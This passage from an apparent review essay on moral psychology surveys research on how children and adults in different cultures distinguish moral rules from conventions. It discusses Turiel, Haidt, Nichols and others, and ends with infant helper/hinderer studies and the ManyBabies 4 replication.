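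Researchers repeated such interviews many times over the following decade. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that most children distinguished the two kinds of misdeed by their fourth birthday, and often earlier, and calls the results "an overwhelming victory for Turiel" over Piaget and Kohlberg. Dahl and Srinivasan (2026), in *Moral Development*, still regard the finding as well established. They write that three- and four-year-olds typically say hitting would be wrong even if there were no rule against it and adults allowed it.

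However, Wainryb, Shaw and colleagues (2004), in *Children's Thinking About Diversity of Belief in the Early School Years*, cite several studies, including Smetana's, as evidence that children under seven or eight tend to judge conventions as if they held everywhere. A four-year-old may know that her teacher can allow pyjamas without realizing that another school might already allow them. Piaget was therefore partly right, because small children do think the rules of a game are more fixed than they are. But he was wrong about hitting, which they do not think an adult can make acceptable.

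He and Kohlberg may have missed this because of how they questioned children. Vaish and Tomasello point out that both studied only judgments that children could put into words. It is easier to answer "Would it be OK if the teacher said so?" than to explain whether Heinz should steal the drug. Nucci adds that real situations often combine the two kinds of rule. In the United States, queueing for cinema tickets is a convention, but it is also how people there take turns, so pushing in is unfair. Heinz's story is more complicated still, as it involves property, law, marriage and a person's life. On this view, Kohlberg's stages partly measured how well people can combine several kinds of consideration. That ability improves with age, even if people could always tell the different kinds apart.

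In the early experiments, the moral misdeeds were often worse than the conventional ones. If children simply have firmer views about worse behaviour, they might have given the answers Turiel predicted even without separate concepts of morality and convention. Elizabeth Fitton and Ann Dowker tested this by choosing moral and conventional misdeeds that children considered equally serious. According to their 2002 conference paper, which the philosopher David Shoemaker quotes, the children did not distinguish the two and even tended to judge the conventional rules more obligatory. The example of the pyjamas and the pencil suggests that seriousness cannot be the whole explanation, but a single unpublished result is not enough to settle how much seriousness explains.

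It is also unclear whether the questions identify *moral* judgments in particular. Turiel took his criteria from philosophers who never agreed on them, and he did not try to show that the criteria were correct. Defenders reply that the answers tend to go together, since children who say that an act would be wrong even if it were permitted also tend to say that it would be wrong elsewhere. This suggests that the interview picks out a real kind of judgment, whatever we call it. But most of the evidence comes from playground examples such as hitting and stealing, and researchers disagree about whether the answers still go together when adults, or people in other cultures, consider more varied cases.

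### How would a child know?

A four-year-old who thinks that hitting would be wrong even without a rule presumably has some other reason for thinking so. Turiel thinks she works it out from what she sees. He imagines a nursery school child who wants to use a swing, pushes off the child who is on it and hits him. A child who is watching connects the victim's pain with pain she has felt herself, and considers why the attacker did it. She then compares what happened with what would have happened without the hitting, and finds the second outcome better. She concludes that people ought not to hit each other, without needing to be told this or to know of any rule. By contrast, wearing pyjamas to school would not in itself upset anyone who had not heard of the rule against it, so a child can learn that it is wrong only from other people.

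This account explains why children distinguish moral rules from conventions so early, and why they mention harm when they justify moral rules but not conventions. It also fits the preschool observations, because a child who has been hit does not need a teacher to tell her that something bad has happened. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds several gaps in the account.

The child has to decide whether the attacker had a good enough reason, but Turiel does not say how she can tell good reasons from bad ones. He also does not say why she prefers that the other boy not be hurt, when she is only watching and is not being hurt herself. Even if she does prefer this, it does not follow that people ought not to hit each other. It might be better if everyone gave their toys away, but children do not conclude that keeping a toy is wrong. She seems to need a further premise, perhaps that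 people should not cause pain without a good reason, and this is close to the moral rule she was supposed to be working out. Turiel also does not explain how she gets from thinking that the act is wrong to thinking that it would be wrong even if the teacher allowed it.

Developmental constructivists could answer that reasoning always starts somewhere, and that a child who can sympathize with others does not need much else. But rival theories fill the gaps differently. The philosopher Shaun Nichols thinks that children learn both kinds of rule from other people, but come to treat rules against hurting people as more than conventions because seeing or imagining someone in pain upsets them. If he is right about emotion, rules against disgusting behaviour should also seem like more than conventions. He asked adults about a dinner guest who spits in his water before drinking it, and they tended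 to say that this would be wrong even if the hosts allowed it.

Edward Royzman and two colleagues repeated this experiment and also asked whether the guest's behaviour had a bad effect on anyone. The 71% of participants who said it did were more likely to think the behaviour wrong whatever the hosts said, so they may have been responding to harm. Royzman and his colleagues suggest that humans have an innate prohibition on harming others, which gives some of the rules they learn a special status.

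Rottman and Kelemen (2012) give some support to the idea that feelings and information work together in children's moral judgments. They told children about strange but apparently harmless acts. The children consistently judged these acts wrong only when the researchers both made them feel disgusted and told them the acts were unnatural.

These theories differ on where the distinction comes from, but all are consistent with young children making it. Which theory is right does affect how much the distinction counts as evidence. On Turiel's account, a child condemns hitting because she has noticed something about hitting itself, whereas on Nichols's she condemns it partly because of how she feels about a rule she was taught.

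### When two people disagree

A child can pass Turiel's test without believing in stance-independent moral truths. Nichols and Folds-Bennett (2003), in *Are children moral objectivists?*, make this point using words like "icky" and "fun". A girl may think slugs are icky whatever her teacher says, and that they would be icky in any other town. But on reflection she might agree that "icky" only describes how people react to slugs. She might think of "wrong" in the same way, as Prinz does.

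They therefore asked children between four and six to compare moral statements with statements about taste. If a child agreed that grapes are yummy, the interviewer said that some people don't think so, and asked whether grapes are yummy "for some people" or "for real". The interviewer asked the same question about whether it is good for a monkey to help another that is hurt. The children tended to say that grapes are yummy for some people, but that helping is good for real. The interviewer also asked whether these things were true long ago, before there were any people, and the children tended to say that they were, including that grapes were yummy.

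Wainryb and her colleagues asked more directly whether people who disagree can both be right. They interviewed 96 American children aged five, seven and nine. Each child first gave an opinion, such as that it is wrong to hit and kick other children, and then heard about two characters, one who agreed and one who disagreed. The table gives the percentage of children who said both characters were right.

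| Subject of the disagreement | Age 5 | Age 7 | Age 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morality: whether it is OK to hit children or break their toys | 0% | 0% | 6% |
| Plain fact: whether pencils fall up or down, or rain is wet | 0% | 3% | 6% |
| Uncertain fact: why a dog will not eat or play | 37% | 48% | 69% |
| Taste: whether ice cream tastes good, or red flowers are pretty | 35% | 66% | 94% |

Half of the children heard that the character who disagreed with them was a grown-up, and this made no significant difference to whether they thought both could be right. If young children judged only out of respect for authority, at least some of the five-year-olds should have changed their answer when an adult said hitting was fine, and none did.

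The researchers also asked whether it was OK for the character to hold the belief. Most children thought it acceptable to believe that pencils fall up, but only 6% of the five-year-olds and 22% of the nine-year-olds thought it acceptable to believe that hitting is fine. The children worried about where such a belief would lead, and one said of the character, "then she's gonna start hurting little kids".

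But children do not think every moral question has a single right answer. In *Can only one person be right?*, Heiphetz and Young (2016) asked 84 children aged four to six, and 49 adults, about several disagreements. When the question was whether it is better to share or to pull someone's hair, the children were as likely to say that only one person could be right as they were about facts. When it was whether it is worse to stamp on someone's foot or to hit someone, they said so only about half the time, and when both acts were kind they usually said that both people could be right. Adults showed a similar pattern but, except on facts, were less likely than children to say that only one person could be right. Both groups may have thought that stamping and hitting are equally bad, but the researchers found the same difference between clear and disputed cases when they asked about issues such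 as whether people may tell small, kind lies.

Pölzler (2016), in *Revisiting Folk Moral Realism*, objects that studies like these do not show that people are realists. Wainryb's characters seem to live in the same community, so a cultural relativist would also say that at most one of them is right, the one who agrees with the community's standards. The answers count only against the view that whatever a person believes is right for that person. Pölzler also thinks that Nichols and Folds-Bennett's questions were ambiguous, because a child who says that something is good "for some people" may only mean that some people think it is good.

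The natural way to meet his first objection is to bring in someone from a different society. Schmidt, Gonzalez-Cabrera and Tomasello (2017) did this with puppets in *Children's developing metaethical judgments*, adapting the study in which Sarkissian and his colleagues asked students about Mamilons and Pentars. They showed 136 German children aged four, six and nine short films in which a puppet was about to tear up another's drawing or pull her hair. A local puppet called Max said that this was wrong. Some children heard another local puppet say that it was OK. Others heard this from Bontakon, a worm-like creature from a planet whose inhabitants eat grass, hate ice cream and never sleep.

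Most children at every age said that only one of the two could be right. The four- and six-year-olds said this whether Max was arguing with a neighbour or with Bontakon. The nine-year-olds were more willing to say that both could be right when Bontakon disagreed, and their answers in that case were not clearly different from chance. Who disagreed did not affect their answers in the same way when the puppets argued about whether someone could turn a stone into an elephant.

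The younger children's answers are hard to reconcile with cultural relativism if the children understood that Bontakon's society might have different rules. They may not have, since the researchers had told them about his planet's food and sleeping habits but not its rules on pulling hair. The four-year-olds also sided with the puppet who approved of the misdeed in 27% of the moral cases, so the task may have confused some of them. Only the nine-year-olds clearly responded differently to Bontakon, but the statistical test of whether the effect depended on age was not significant. The study gives fairly good evidence that nine-year-olds can take a judge's background into account, but weaker evidence that younger children cannot.

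### Could the children be wrong?

The interviews show that children do not treat all rules as conventions. From about age four, most think hitting is wrong for some reason other than an adult forbidding it, and most younger schoolchildren believe that someone who approves of hitting is mistaken. This is a problem for the view that people first learn morality as a list of acceptable and unacceptable choices and only later come to see more in it.

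This evidence does not show that the children are right. About two thirds of Wainryb's five-year-olds also said that only one person could be right about matters of taste, such as whether chocolate ice cream tastes good, and most adults would say they were wrong. A conventionalist can say that children make the same mistake about hitting and never grow out of it because nobody corrects them. Parents often tell a child that other people like different food, but seldom that other people prefer different rules about hitting.

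A realist can answer that the nine-year-olds were not applying one crude idea of truth to everything. They had learned to treat taste as a matter of opinion, with 94% saying that both sides could be right, but almost none of them said this about hitting. This is a fair point about how children think, but people can draw a careful distinction and still be wrong about what belongs on each side of it.

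Piaget's view would also have posed little threat to moral realism if it had been right. If every four-year-old thought that hitting was wrong only because adults forbid it, they might be mistaken about why it is wrong, as many of them are about whether a whale is a fish.

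## Do adults and other cultures draw the same line between morality and convention?

Most of Turiel's evidence comes from interviews about acts such as pushing a child off a swing or wearing pyjamas to school. *Two Theories About the Cognitive Architecture Underlying Morality* (Kelly and Stich, 2008) lists studies that found the same two patterns of answers among Korean children, Ijo children in Nigeria and Chinese preschoolers. But almost every harmful act in these studies could happen in a schoolyard, and adults also make moral judgments about funerals, sex, food and war. Since the 1980s critics have argued that many people, especially outside the Western middle class, do not divide rules about these matters into moral and conventional ones the way the children in Turiel's studies divided theirs.

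### Bhubaneswar and Chicago

The story of the widow who eats fish comes from a study that Shweder, Mahapatra and Miller designed partly to test Turiel's theory. They presented 39 cases and asked eight questions about them, including whether the act was a sin, whether it would be best if everyone in the world followed the rule, and whether people could change the rule if most wanted to. The Indian participants condemned the widow, and also an eldest son who had a haircut and ate chicken the day after his father died, and they treated the rules against both acts as universal and unalterable. Shweder and his colleagues concluded that people in Bhubaneswar made little or no use of the idea of a convention.

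Turiel, Killen and Helwig replied in the same year that the Indians thought these acts were harmful. The Indians believed that the widow's meal could make her husband's spirit suffer, and Shweder had noted in an earlier paper that they believed the son's meal would keep his father's soul from salvation. Turiel and his colleagues also pointed out that Shweder's questions had turned up few conventions even among the Americans, so the questions may have been bad at detecting conventions.

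The reply about harm resembles Duncker's explanation of why an Arctic people might approve of killing aged parents, and it is convincing for these two cases. But it makes Turiel's theory less informative. If offending a spirit counts as harm, almost any rule can be moral for people who believe that breaking it causes harm, and we cannot tell in advance which rules a society will treat as moral.

### Harmless stories

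A better test would use acts that people condemn even though they think nobody is hurt. Haidt, Koller and Dias (1993) wrote five stories about such acts for *Affect, Culture, and Morality, or Is It Wrong to Eat Your Dog?* A woman cuts up an old national flag and cleans her bathroom with the rags. A son breaks his promise to his dying mother to visit her grave every week. A family eats its dog after a car kills it. A brother and sister kiss passionately in secret. A man has sex with a dead chicken before cooking and eating it.

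The researchers interviewed 360 people in Philadelphia and in two Brazilian cities, Porto Alegre in the wealthy south and Recife in the poor northeast. In each city they chose 30 richer and 30 poorer children aged 10 to 12, and the same numbers of adults aged 19 to 26. The richer adults were university students. The interviewers asked whether the act in each story hurt anyone, whether seeing it would bother the participant, and whether somebody should stop or punish the person who did it. They also described two countries, one where people often do the same thing and one where they never do, and asked whether both customs were OK or one was bad. The table gives the average percentage of harmless stories for which people said one custom was bad. The children did not hear the story about the chicken, and Philadelphia's school board would not allow the one about the kiss in its schools, so the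 poorer children there heard a substitute.

| City | Poorer adults | Students | Poorer children | Richer children |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philadelphia | 63% | 14% | 72% | 25% |
| Porto Alegre | 64% | 29% | 86% | 58% |
| Recife | 70% | 26% | 93% | 82% |

Students in Recife answered more like students in Philadelphia than like their poorer neighbours. Haidt later wrote that class made much more difference than country. This is true of the adults, but among the children the city mattered too. Richer children in Recife condemned more than poorer children in Philadelphia.

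Beliefs about harm do not explain the gap between the classes. Adults named a victim other than the person who did the act in only 13% of cases, and richer and poorer adults did not differ significantly in how often they saw harm of any kind. Among cases that a participant had called both harmless and upsetting, the poorer adults in Philadelphia still condemned 60% of the customs, while the students condemned 10%.

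The groups differed in more than income. In Philadelphia, all the richer participants were white and all the poorer ones were Black. The interviewers there approached the adults on a university campus and outside a McDonald's. But race cannot explain the result in Porto Alegre, where all the participants were white.

Royzman, Landy and Goodwin proposed another explanation in 2014. To see that wearing pyjamas to work is wrong only by convention, a person has to imagine a place with a different rule, and some people are less practised at this. In their study, people who did worse on a test of whether they check their first intuitions were more likely to say that wearing pyjamas to work would be wrong even in a country where everyone had agreed to allow it. They speculated that poverty impairs this kind of thinking, and that this, more than different values, produced Haidt's results. But they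 did not compare richer and poorer people, and Haidt's figures are evidence against their explanation. Only 10% of the poorer adults in Philadelphia thought it would be a bad custom for a boy to ignore his school's uniform, so they could evidently imagine a country with a different rule about clothes, but they did not think of the flag or the dog in the same way.

### Asking the same question

Turiel's interviewers always ask whether an act would still be wrong if someone in charge allowed it, but Haidt's team asked about punishment instead of authority. Turiel's collaborators reject punishment as a test because people also punish breaches of convention. Haidt's results support this objection, since 60% of all the adults wanted to stop or punish the boy without a uniform, but only 17% thought that one of the two countries had a bad custom.

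Stich adds that Shweder's questions differed from both Turiel's and Haidt's, so all three teams may have been using "moral" for different sets of judgments. He calls this the Tower of Babel problem. Researchers cannot solve it just by asking people which issues are moral. When Jennifer Cole Wright and her colleagues had participants sort 40 issues, 72% classified the death penalty as nonmoral and 10% classified rape as nonmoral. Some languages may not have a good equivalent for the word "moral."

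Haidt's question about two countries is at least similar to Turiel's question about a distant town, so his results are still some evidence. But the question may partly measure how willing people are to criticize foreigners. When the story was about a girl who pushes a boy off a swing and hurts him, only half of the students in Recife said that one of the two countries' customs was bad.

Berniūnas, Dranseika and Sousa (2016), in *Are there different moral domains?*, asked questions much closer to Turiel's. They gave each of 266 students in Ulan Bator, the capital of Mongolia, two short stories. Students who thought an act wrong then said whether it would still be wrong if an authority they trusted said otherwise, and whether it would be wrong in a country where everyone thought otherwise. All the students also said whether the act harmed anyone or was unfair to anyone. The table covers six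 of the twelve stories.

| Story | Thought it wrong | Of these, thought it wrong in both imagined cases |
|---|---|---|
| Hitting | 41 of 43 | 83% |
| Cheating | 51 of 51 | 78% |
| Disrespect for the flag | 40 of 42 | 85% |
| Defiling a temple | 35 of 47 | 83% |
| Eating a pet dog | 37 of 47 | 68% |
| Eating with the hands | 27 of 41 | 67% |

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this study and another by Berniūnas and his colleagues, published in 2020, found that people often gave Turiel's moral pattern of answers about acts they considered harmless. Stich concludes that Haidt was right after all.

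The Mongolian figures are less clear than this suggests. Many students thought the acts unfair to someone, and Turiel counts injustice as a moral matter, so some of their judgments fit his theory. The moral pattern was significantly more common for harm and cheating than for breaches of convention such as eating with the hands, but it was not significantly more common for offences against authority, the group or purity. Yet two thirds of those who objected to eating with the hands also thought it wrong in both imagined cases, which Turiel would not expect. For these students, the difference between harm and etiquette seems to have been one of degree.

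Turiel had met a similar problem in the United States. In 1991 he, Carolyn Hildebrandt and Cecilia Wainryb reported that many high school and college students thought incest was wrong whatever the law said, and wrong in other countries too. Most of these students appealed to custom, or to what is psychologically, biologically or religiously normal, rather than to harm, justice or rights. By Turiel's own test these judgments were moral, but his team reserved the word for simpler cases such as killing and rape. If "moral" applies only to judgments about harm, justice and rights, no experiment could show that people also have moral objections to anything else.

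*Representations of moral violations* suggests reconciling the two theories by reading Turiel's as a description of the features people associate with moral wrongs, and Haidt's as an account of which acts different people count as moral wrongs. If this is right, a student in Philadelphia and a poorer neighbour could share the same idea of a moral wrong but disagree about whether eating one's dog is an example.

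### Whipping, slavery and theft

The experiments with flags and dogs tested whether people have moral objections to harmless acts. In *Harm, Affect, and the Moral/Conventional Distinction*, Kelly, Stich and colleagues (2007) instead tested whether people always treat harm as wrong regardless of time, place and authority. They noted that even a study of imprisoned murderers had used schoolyard examples, and they gave 1,635 adults harsher cases online. Each participant read two versions of one story and said whether the act was OK. In some pairs, the act was against the rules in only one version.

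| Act | OK if allowed | OK if forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| Threatening and bruising commandos in a mock interrogation | 58% | 9% |
| Spanking a disruptive pupil | 44% | 5% |
| Whipping a sailor | 22% | 6% |
| Abusing a prisoner | 15% | 1% |
| Pulling someone's hair | 14% | 4% |

Other pairs changed the time or place. Participants were much more likely to accept an officer giving a drunken sailor five lashes three hundred years ago than in 2004. The difference was small for slavery, which 11% of participants accepted in ancient Greece and Rome and 7% accepted in the American South.

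These results are hard to reconcile with the view that people always regard rules against harm as independent of authority. But an order forbidding an act gives people a second reason to object, since a teacher who spanks a pupil is then also disobeying her principal. An order allowing the act may change how they see the harm. Paulo Sousa, who worked on the Mongolian study, argues that people consider harm morally wrong only if they think it unjust. For example, a dentist does wrong by hurting a patient to steal a gold tooth, but not by hurting one to repair a tooth. Participants may have thought that commandos who sign up for hard training have no grounds to complain about a bruise, in which case they never saw the permitted act as wrong. Kelly's team also found that the order in which people read the two versions affected most of the results, and was not sure why.

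Fessler, Barrett and colleagues (2015), in *Moral parochialism and contextual contingency across seven societies*, avoided some of these problems. They interviewed 237 adults: two groups of South American horticulturalists, villagers in Fiji, Indonesia, Melanesia and Ukraine, and city dwellers in California. The seven stories described clear injustices, such as a man stealing a stranger's money, beating his wife without provocation, or raping a woman he does not know. Participants rated each act on a five-point scale from extremely bad to extremely good. They then rated it again as if a local authority had said it was not bad, or as if it had happened long ago or in a distant society. The researchers analysed only cases in which the participant had first rated the act bad.

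In all seven societies, people rated the acts as less bad if they happened long ago or far away. An authority's approval had this effect in four societies and tended weakly in the same direction in the other three. Fessler and colleagues explain this by how condemnation benefits the person who expresses it. Someone who denounces a thief in her own village may deter others from robbing her and gain a reputation as a good partner, but she gains little by denouncing a thief in another country or century. *Moral parochialism and causal appraisal of transgressive harm* (2022) reports a similar effect in Los Angeles and Seoul.

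Piazza and Sousa (2016), in *When injustice is at stake, moral judgements are not parochial*, objected that most participants had not lowered their ratings. Fessler's team answered that many people could be expected to repeat their first answer. They added that the effect remained in six of the seven societies even when they reduced the ratings to wrong or not wrong.

Both sides may be right, since an effect can be real even if most people do not show it. But the main finding concerns how bad an act is, whereas Turiel's theory concerns whether it is wrong. Someone may think a theft in ancient Rome was less bad than one next door and still be sure it was wrong. They may also blame a man less if his chief told him the act was acceptable. Fessler and his colleagues say they do not expect people to find remote wrongs acceptable, so their theory is compatible with people believing that some acts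 are wrong everywhere.

### Disgust or harm?

Nichols argued that the rules people treat as more than conventions are tied to feelings, and he calls them "norms with feeling". He asked people about the dinner guest who spits in his water and gave them a questionnaire about how easily they felt disgust. Those who felt disgust less easily rated disgusting behaviour as less serious and were more likely to accept it if the hosts allowed it.

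Royzman, Leeman and Baron replied in 2009 that beliefs about harm explain the results better, since most of their own participants thought the spitting affected others badly. They also suspected that reading about the spitting had influenced how people filled in the questionnaire. When they gave the questionnaire two weeks earlier, disgust no longer predicted whether people thought the behaviour would be wrong without a rule or in another country, but beliefs about harm did.

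The two explanations overlap, because the harm to the other guests is mainly their disgust. Private acts distinguish them better. Haidt's man with the chicken is alone. Only 8% of adults thought anyone else suffered, although 37% thought he might harm himself, mostly by getting sick. Yet 87% of the poorer adults in each city said a country where people did this had a bad custom.

Haidt's team also tested whether people's condemnation of a custom was better predicted by their saying that the act hurt someone or that it would bother them to see it. In the four most tolerant groups, all of them richer, the answer about harm matched the judgment in 66% of cases and the answer about being bothered in 55%. In the seven groups that condemned most, the figures were 56% for harm and 70% for being bothered. So Royzman's account may fit students, the usual participants in such experiments, while Nichols's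 may fit many other people better.

Feeling does not explain everything either. Nichols's college students thought the disgusting behaviour would be wrong even if the hosts allowed it, but they did not think it would be wrong in other places. Kelly's team asked about people who eat parts of their dead relatives at funerals, and 74% of participants accepted this when it happened in a foreign culture, but only 56% when it happened in northern California. If cannibalism disgusts people, Nichols's theory predicts they will condemn it everywhere. But Kelly's team did not measure disgust, and participants may have seen the foreign ritual as a way of honouring the dead.

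### Is moral judgment one kind of thing?

Turiel's test would be more than a convenient definition if moral judgments formed a natural kind, as gold does. Chemists found that the things people call gold share an underlying structure, which explains their other properties and lets us identify gold that doesn't look like gold. Psychologists might find that judgments about clear wrongs share features that regularly occur together. They could then use these features to decide whether a judgment about incest or flags is moral.

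The philosopher Victor Kumar believes that Turiel's criteria are features of this kind. He accepts that there are exceptions, but argues that a natural kind can have some, just as a dog with three legs is still a dog. Stich thinks the exceptions become too numerous once researchers look beyond schoolyard examples. Besides the results on whipping and spitting, he can point to a 1993 study by Nucci and Turiel, in which Orthodox Jewish children said that no authority could cancel certain religious rules, but did not think the rules applied to everyone.

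How rare the exceptions are depends on which acts researchers ask about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the question as open and lists many acts that researchers have hardly studied, including blasphemy, marrying a cousin and failing to circumcise a son. The evidence so far suggests that the features go together reliably for hitting and stealing, but less so for much else that adults consider wrong.

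Philosophers have also looked for evidence in psychopaths, who seem to lack a moral sense. In 1995 the psychologist James Blair compared ten psychopathic prisoners with ten others and found that the psychopaths judged moral and conventional offences the same way. Many philosophers concluded that psychopaths do not make genuine moral judgments. But in 2012 Eyal Aharoni and colleagues tested 109 offenders and found that their overall psychopathy scores did not predict how well they drew the distinction.

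Kelly and Stich prefer a theory that does not divide rules into moral and conventional ones. Stich developed it with Chandra Sripada. It holds that children have an innate mechanism that picks up the rules people around them enforce by punishment, whether these concern violence, food or burial. Once a child has learned a rule, she wants to follow it for its own sake and to punish those who break it. A rule may apply only to certain people, so a child could learn that nobody may hit but that only her school forbids pyjamas. The theory explains why some people in Recife and Bhubaneswar treat rules about food or sex much as others treat rules about violence. It explains less well why children in so many places think that a teacher cannot make hitting acceptable, unless adults everywhere teach them this or the mechanism favours certain rules.

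In *Dissolving the Moral-Conventional Distinction*, Sackris goes further and argues that no distinctive mental process produces moral judgments. People take some norms more seriously than others, but he thinks this depends more on the situation in which they consider a norm than on what the norm is about.

### Moral rules as social norms

Joseph Heath argued in 2017 that philosophers have misused Turiel's research. In a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he says that many of them resist the idea that "morality could simply be a part of culture" because they fear it leads to relativism. When they learned that small children distinguish morality from convention, he says, they took this as proof that moral rules are not social norms, meaning rules that members of a group expect one another to follow and that they enforce with approval or disapproval.

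Heath replies that Turiel claims much less than this. Turiel's conventions are arbitrary rules, like the choice of a school uniform, and most social norms are not arbitrary. Many resemble queueing for cinema tickets, which Nucci regards as partly a convention and partly a matter of fairness. Heath points out that ordinary etiquette is full of such mixed rules, and calls them norms with conventional elements. Turiel also classes much of what philosophers regard as morality as mixed or conventional. So a child who says that hitting would be wrong without a rule shows that she does not think the rule against hitting is arbitrary, but it may still be a social norm.

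The ban on widows eating fish is a rule of this sort. People in Bhubaneswar did not think anyone could change it, yet they learned it from their community, which also enforced it.

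## What do children bring to morality, and what do they take from others?

Children in Bhubaneswar have to learn from their families that widows should not eat fish, but they also need some capacity to learn it. A cat raised in the same house hears the same scoldings but never comes to disapprove of widows eating fish.

Nativists, social learning theorists and developmental constructivists disagree about how much of a child's morality is innate, how much she gets from other people and how much she works out for herself. Their positions are closer than they used to be. According to Dahl and Srinivasan, nativists now accept that culture builds on whatever is innate, and researchers who study how parents pass on their values no longer set out to refute nativism.

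### Helpers and hinderers

In 2007 Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom showed babies a wooden disc with googly eyes that kept trying and failing to climb a hill. In one scene another shape pushed the disc to the top, and in a second scene a different shape pushed it down. When an experimenter then offered the babies both shapes, all 12 six-month-olds and 14 of the 16 ten-month-olds reached for the one that had helped. Other babies saw the same pushes applied to an object that had no eyes and never moved by itself. They showed no preference, so the first group did not simply like upward pushes.

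Later experiments suggested that babies could do more. In one, eight-month-olds preferred a puppet that got in the way of one that had behaved badly. Hamlin came to describe such results as evidence for an "innate moral core".

Scarf, Imuta and colleagues (2012) proposed a simpler explanation in *Social Evaluation or Simple Association*. The climber bounced when it reached the top of the hill but not when it ended up at the bottom, so babies may just like bouncing. When the climber bounced at the bottom instead, babies chose the hinderer. Hamlin (2015) replied in *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants* that the climber in the 2012 study did not keep its eyes on the summit, so it did not clearly seem to want to get there. When its gaze was fixed uphill, babies preferred the helper again. The reply is sensible, but it means that the effect depends on small details of the display.

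In *Infants' Evaluation of Prosocial and Antisocial Agents*, Margoni and Surian (2018) pooled 61 results from 26 reports, covering 1,244 children between 4 and 32 months old. About 68% chose the kinder character, and older children did so no more often than younger ones. The share was 70% in published work and 64% in unpublished work. Correcting for publication bias, the tendency for null results to go unpublished, also lowered the overall figure to about 64%. Hamlin's laboratories produced 30 of the 61 results.

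*Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* (Lucca, Yuen and colleagues, 2025) reported a later and much larger test, ManyBabies 4, in which 37 laboratories on five continents showed the hill scene on film to 1,018 babies aged five and a half to ten and a half months. The researchers, who included Hamlin, had registered their plan in advance. They could analyse the choices of 567 babies. Among those who saw the disc trying to climb, 49.34% chose the helper. Among those who saw the shapes push a lifeless object, 55.85% chose the one that had pushed it up. Neither figure differed reliably from the 50% expected by chance.

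Suppose about 280 of the 567 babies saw the social version. If the true preference were 64%, chance would seldom produce a sample below 58%, and almost never one at 49%. So the result rules out a preference as large as earlier studies suggested, at least for this film and these ages, but not a weak one of, say, 53%.

### What went wrong?

Michael Frank, a psychologist who took part in the project, offered two explanations in Babies Learning Language's *Some thoughts on ManyBabies 4* (2024). The original finding may have been a false positive, or the preference may be real but this film a poor way to elicit it, perhaps because it moved too fast for babies. The project tested a thousand babies but showed them only one film, so the result may not hold for other films. In an earlier ManyBabies project, the choice of method had changed the results a good deal, while differences between groups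 of babies had mattered less. Frank thought both explanations remained open, and admitted that the second was also discouraging, since experts had worked together to design the best display they could.

In a later paper, *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers*, Woo, Tsang and Hamlin (2026) offer further reasons. They suggest that babies respond more strongly to a scene in which one puppet drops a ball and another returns it or runs off with it. They also think that looking may be a more sensitive measure than reaching, because a baby reaches only once and for a toy that a stranger holds out. Finally, they add that ManyBabies 4 took place shortly after the Covid lockdowns, when babies may have been unusually wary of strangers. But the lockdowns cannot explain the earlier failures. In *Probing the Strength of Infants' Preference for Helpers over Hinderers*, Salvadori, Blazsekova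 and colleagues (2015) report two attempts to repeat a study in which 75% of nine-month-olds chose a helpful puppet, and neither attempt found a preference.

Woo and his colleagues tested the ball scene themselves, over video calls with babies at home. Of 24 eleven-month-olds, 22 looked longer at the helper, for about ten seconds on average against six and a half for the hinderer. When one puppet acted one way four times and then the opposite way once, babies looked longer at the more helpful puppet in only one of three analyses. When the single opposite action came first, they showed no preference.

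Geraci, Surian and colleagues (2025), in *Human newborns spontaneously attend to prosocial interactions*, tested still younger babies at a hospital in Catania, Sicily. They showed five-day-olds two films side by side. In one, a grey ball pushed a struggling ball up a slope, and in the other a ball pushed it down. Fourteen of 18 newborns looked longer at the helping, as did 14 of 18 when the researchers repeated the experiment. When the ball on the slope was inert, only 6 of 18 looked longer at the upward push. The team did not repeat this comparison because the lead researcher lost access to newborns when moving to another university.

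Here are the main results side by side:

| Study | Infants | How they showed a preference | Share favouring the helper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom (2007) | 28 | Reaching | 93% |
| Margoni and Surian, 61 pooled results | 1,244 | Choosing, giving or helping | 68% |
| Lucca and colleagues, ManyBabies 4 | 567, in two conditions | Reaching | 49% |
| Geraci and colleagues, two experiments | 36 | Looking | 78% |
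| Woo and colleagues, consistent puppets | 24 | Looking | 92% |
| *Infants’ Social Evaluations Revisited*, 181 pooled results | 4,036 | Choosing and looking | 64% |

The last row comes from an update of Margoni and Surian's analysis. The update found no sign of publication bias, but studies with more babies reported smaller effects, which is a common symptom of that bias. There is also a general reason to trust the large replication more than the pooled figures. In 2020 Amanda Kvarven, Eirik Strømland and Magnus Johannesson compared 15 meta-analyses in psychology with large preregistered replications of the same effects, and the effects in the meta-analyses were almost three times as large.

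Still, it would be odd to conclude that babies have no such preference. The newborn and video-call studies measured looking, which ManyBabies 4 did not test. On the It's Innate podcast episode *Moral kombat (with Kiley Hamlin)* (2026), Hamlin discussed her recent trouble repeating classic findings in the laboratory, though not online. For now, the evidence that babies act on a preference is weak. The evidence that they show one in what they watch is better but comes from small groups. A large replication of the looking studies by independent researchers would help more than another pooled estimate.

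### Would such a preference be moral?

In UBC Psychology's *Kindness counts—even to a five-day-old baby*, Hamlin argues that newborns can hardly have learned to prefer helping, because they sleep most of the time and see too poorly to make out an act of kindness across a room. This is a good argument that any preference they have is unlearned, but not that it is moral. In the films the newborns watched, the helping ball moves the way the other ball is trying to go, and the hindering ball moves against it. A newborn who liked to watch things move in step would therefore look longer at the helping. The newborns also looked longer at a ball that approached another than at one that backed away, though approaching is not in itself virtuous. Geraci and her colleagues leave open whether the preference is moral.

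A preference for helpers need not be a moral judgment, since a baby may like the helper as she likes a smiling face, without thinking that the hinderer did anything wrong. Audun Dahl found in 2016 that many babies in their second year themselves hit, bite or kick people who have not provoked them, often without seeming upset.

Other early responses are less controversial. Newborns cry more when they hear another newborn cry, and by their second birthday most children sometimes try to comfort a person in distress. These responses give a child a reason to notice harm, as Turiel's account of moral learning requires, but they do not amount to knowing that harm is forbidden.

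Evidence from babies alone does not settle whether morality is innate. Beards are innate but appear years after birth, and newborns know their mother's voice because they learned it in the womb. An innate moral sense might likewise emerge only at age three.

### Children who correct puppets

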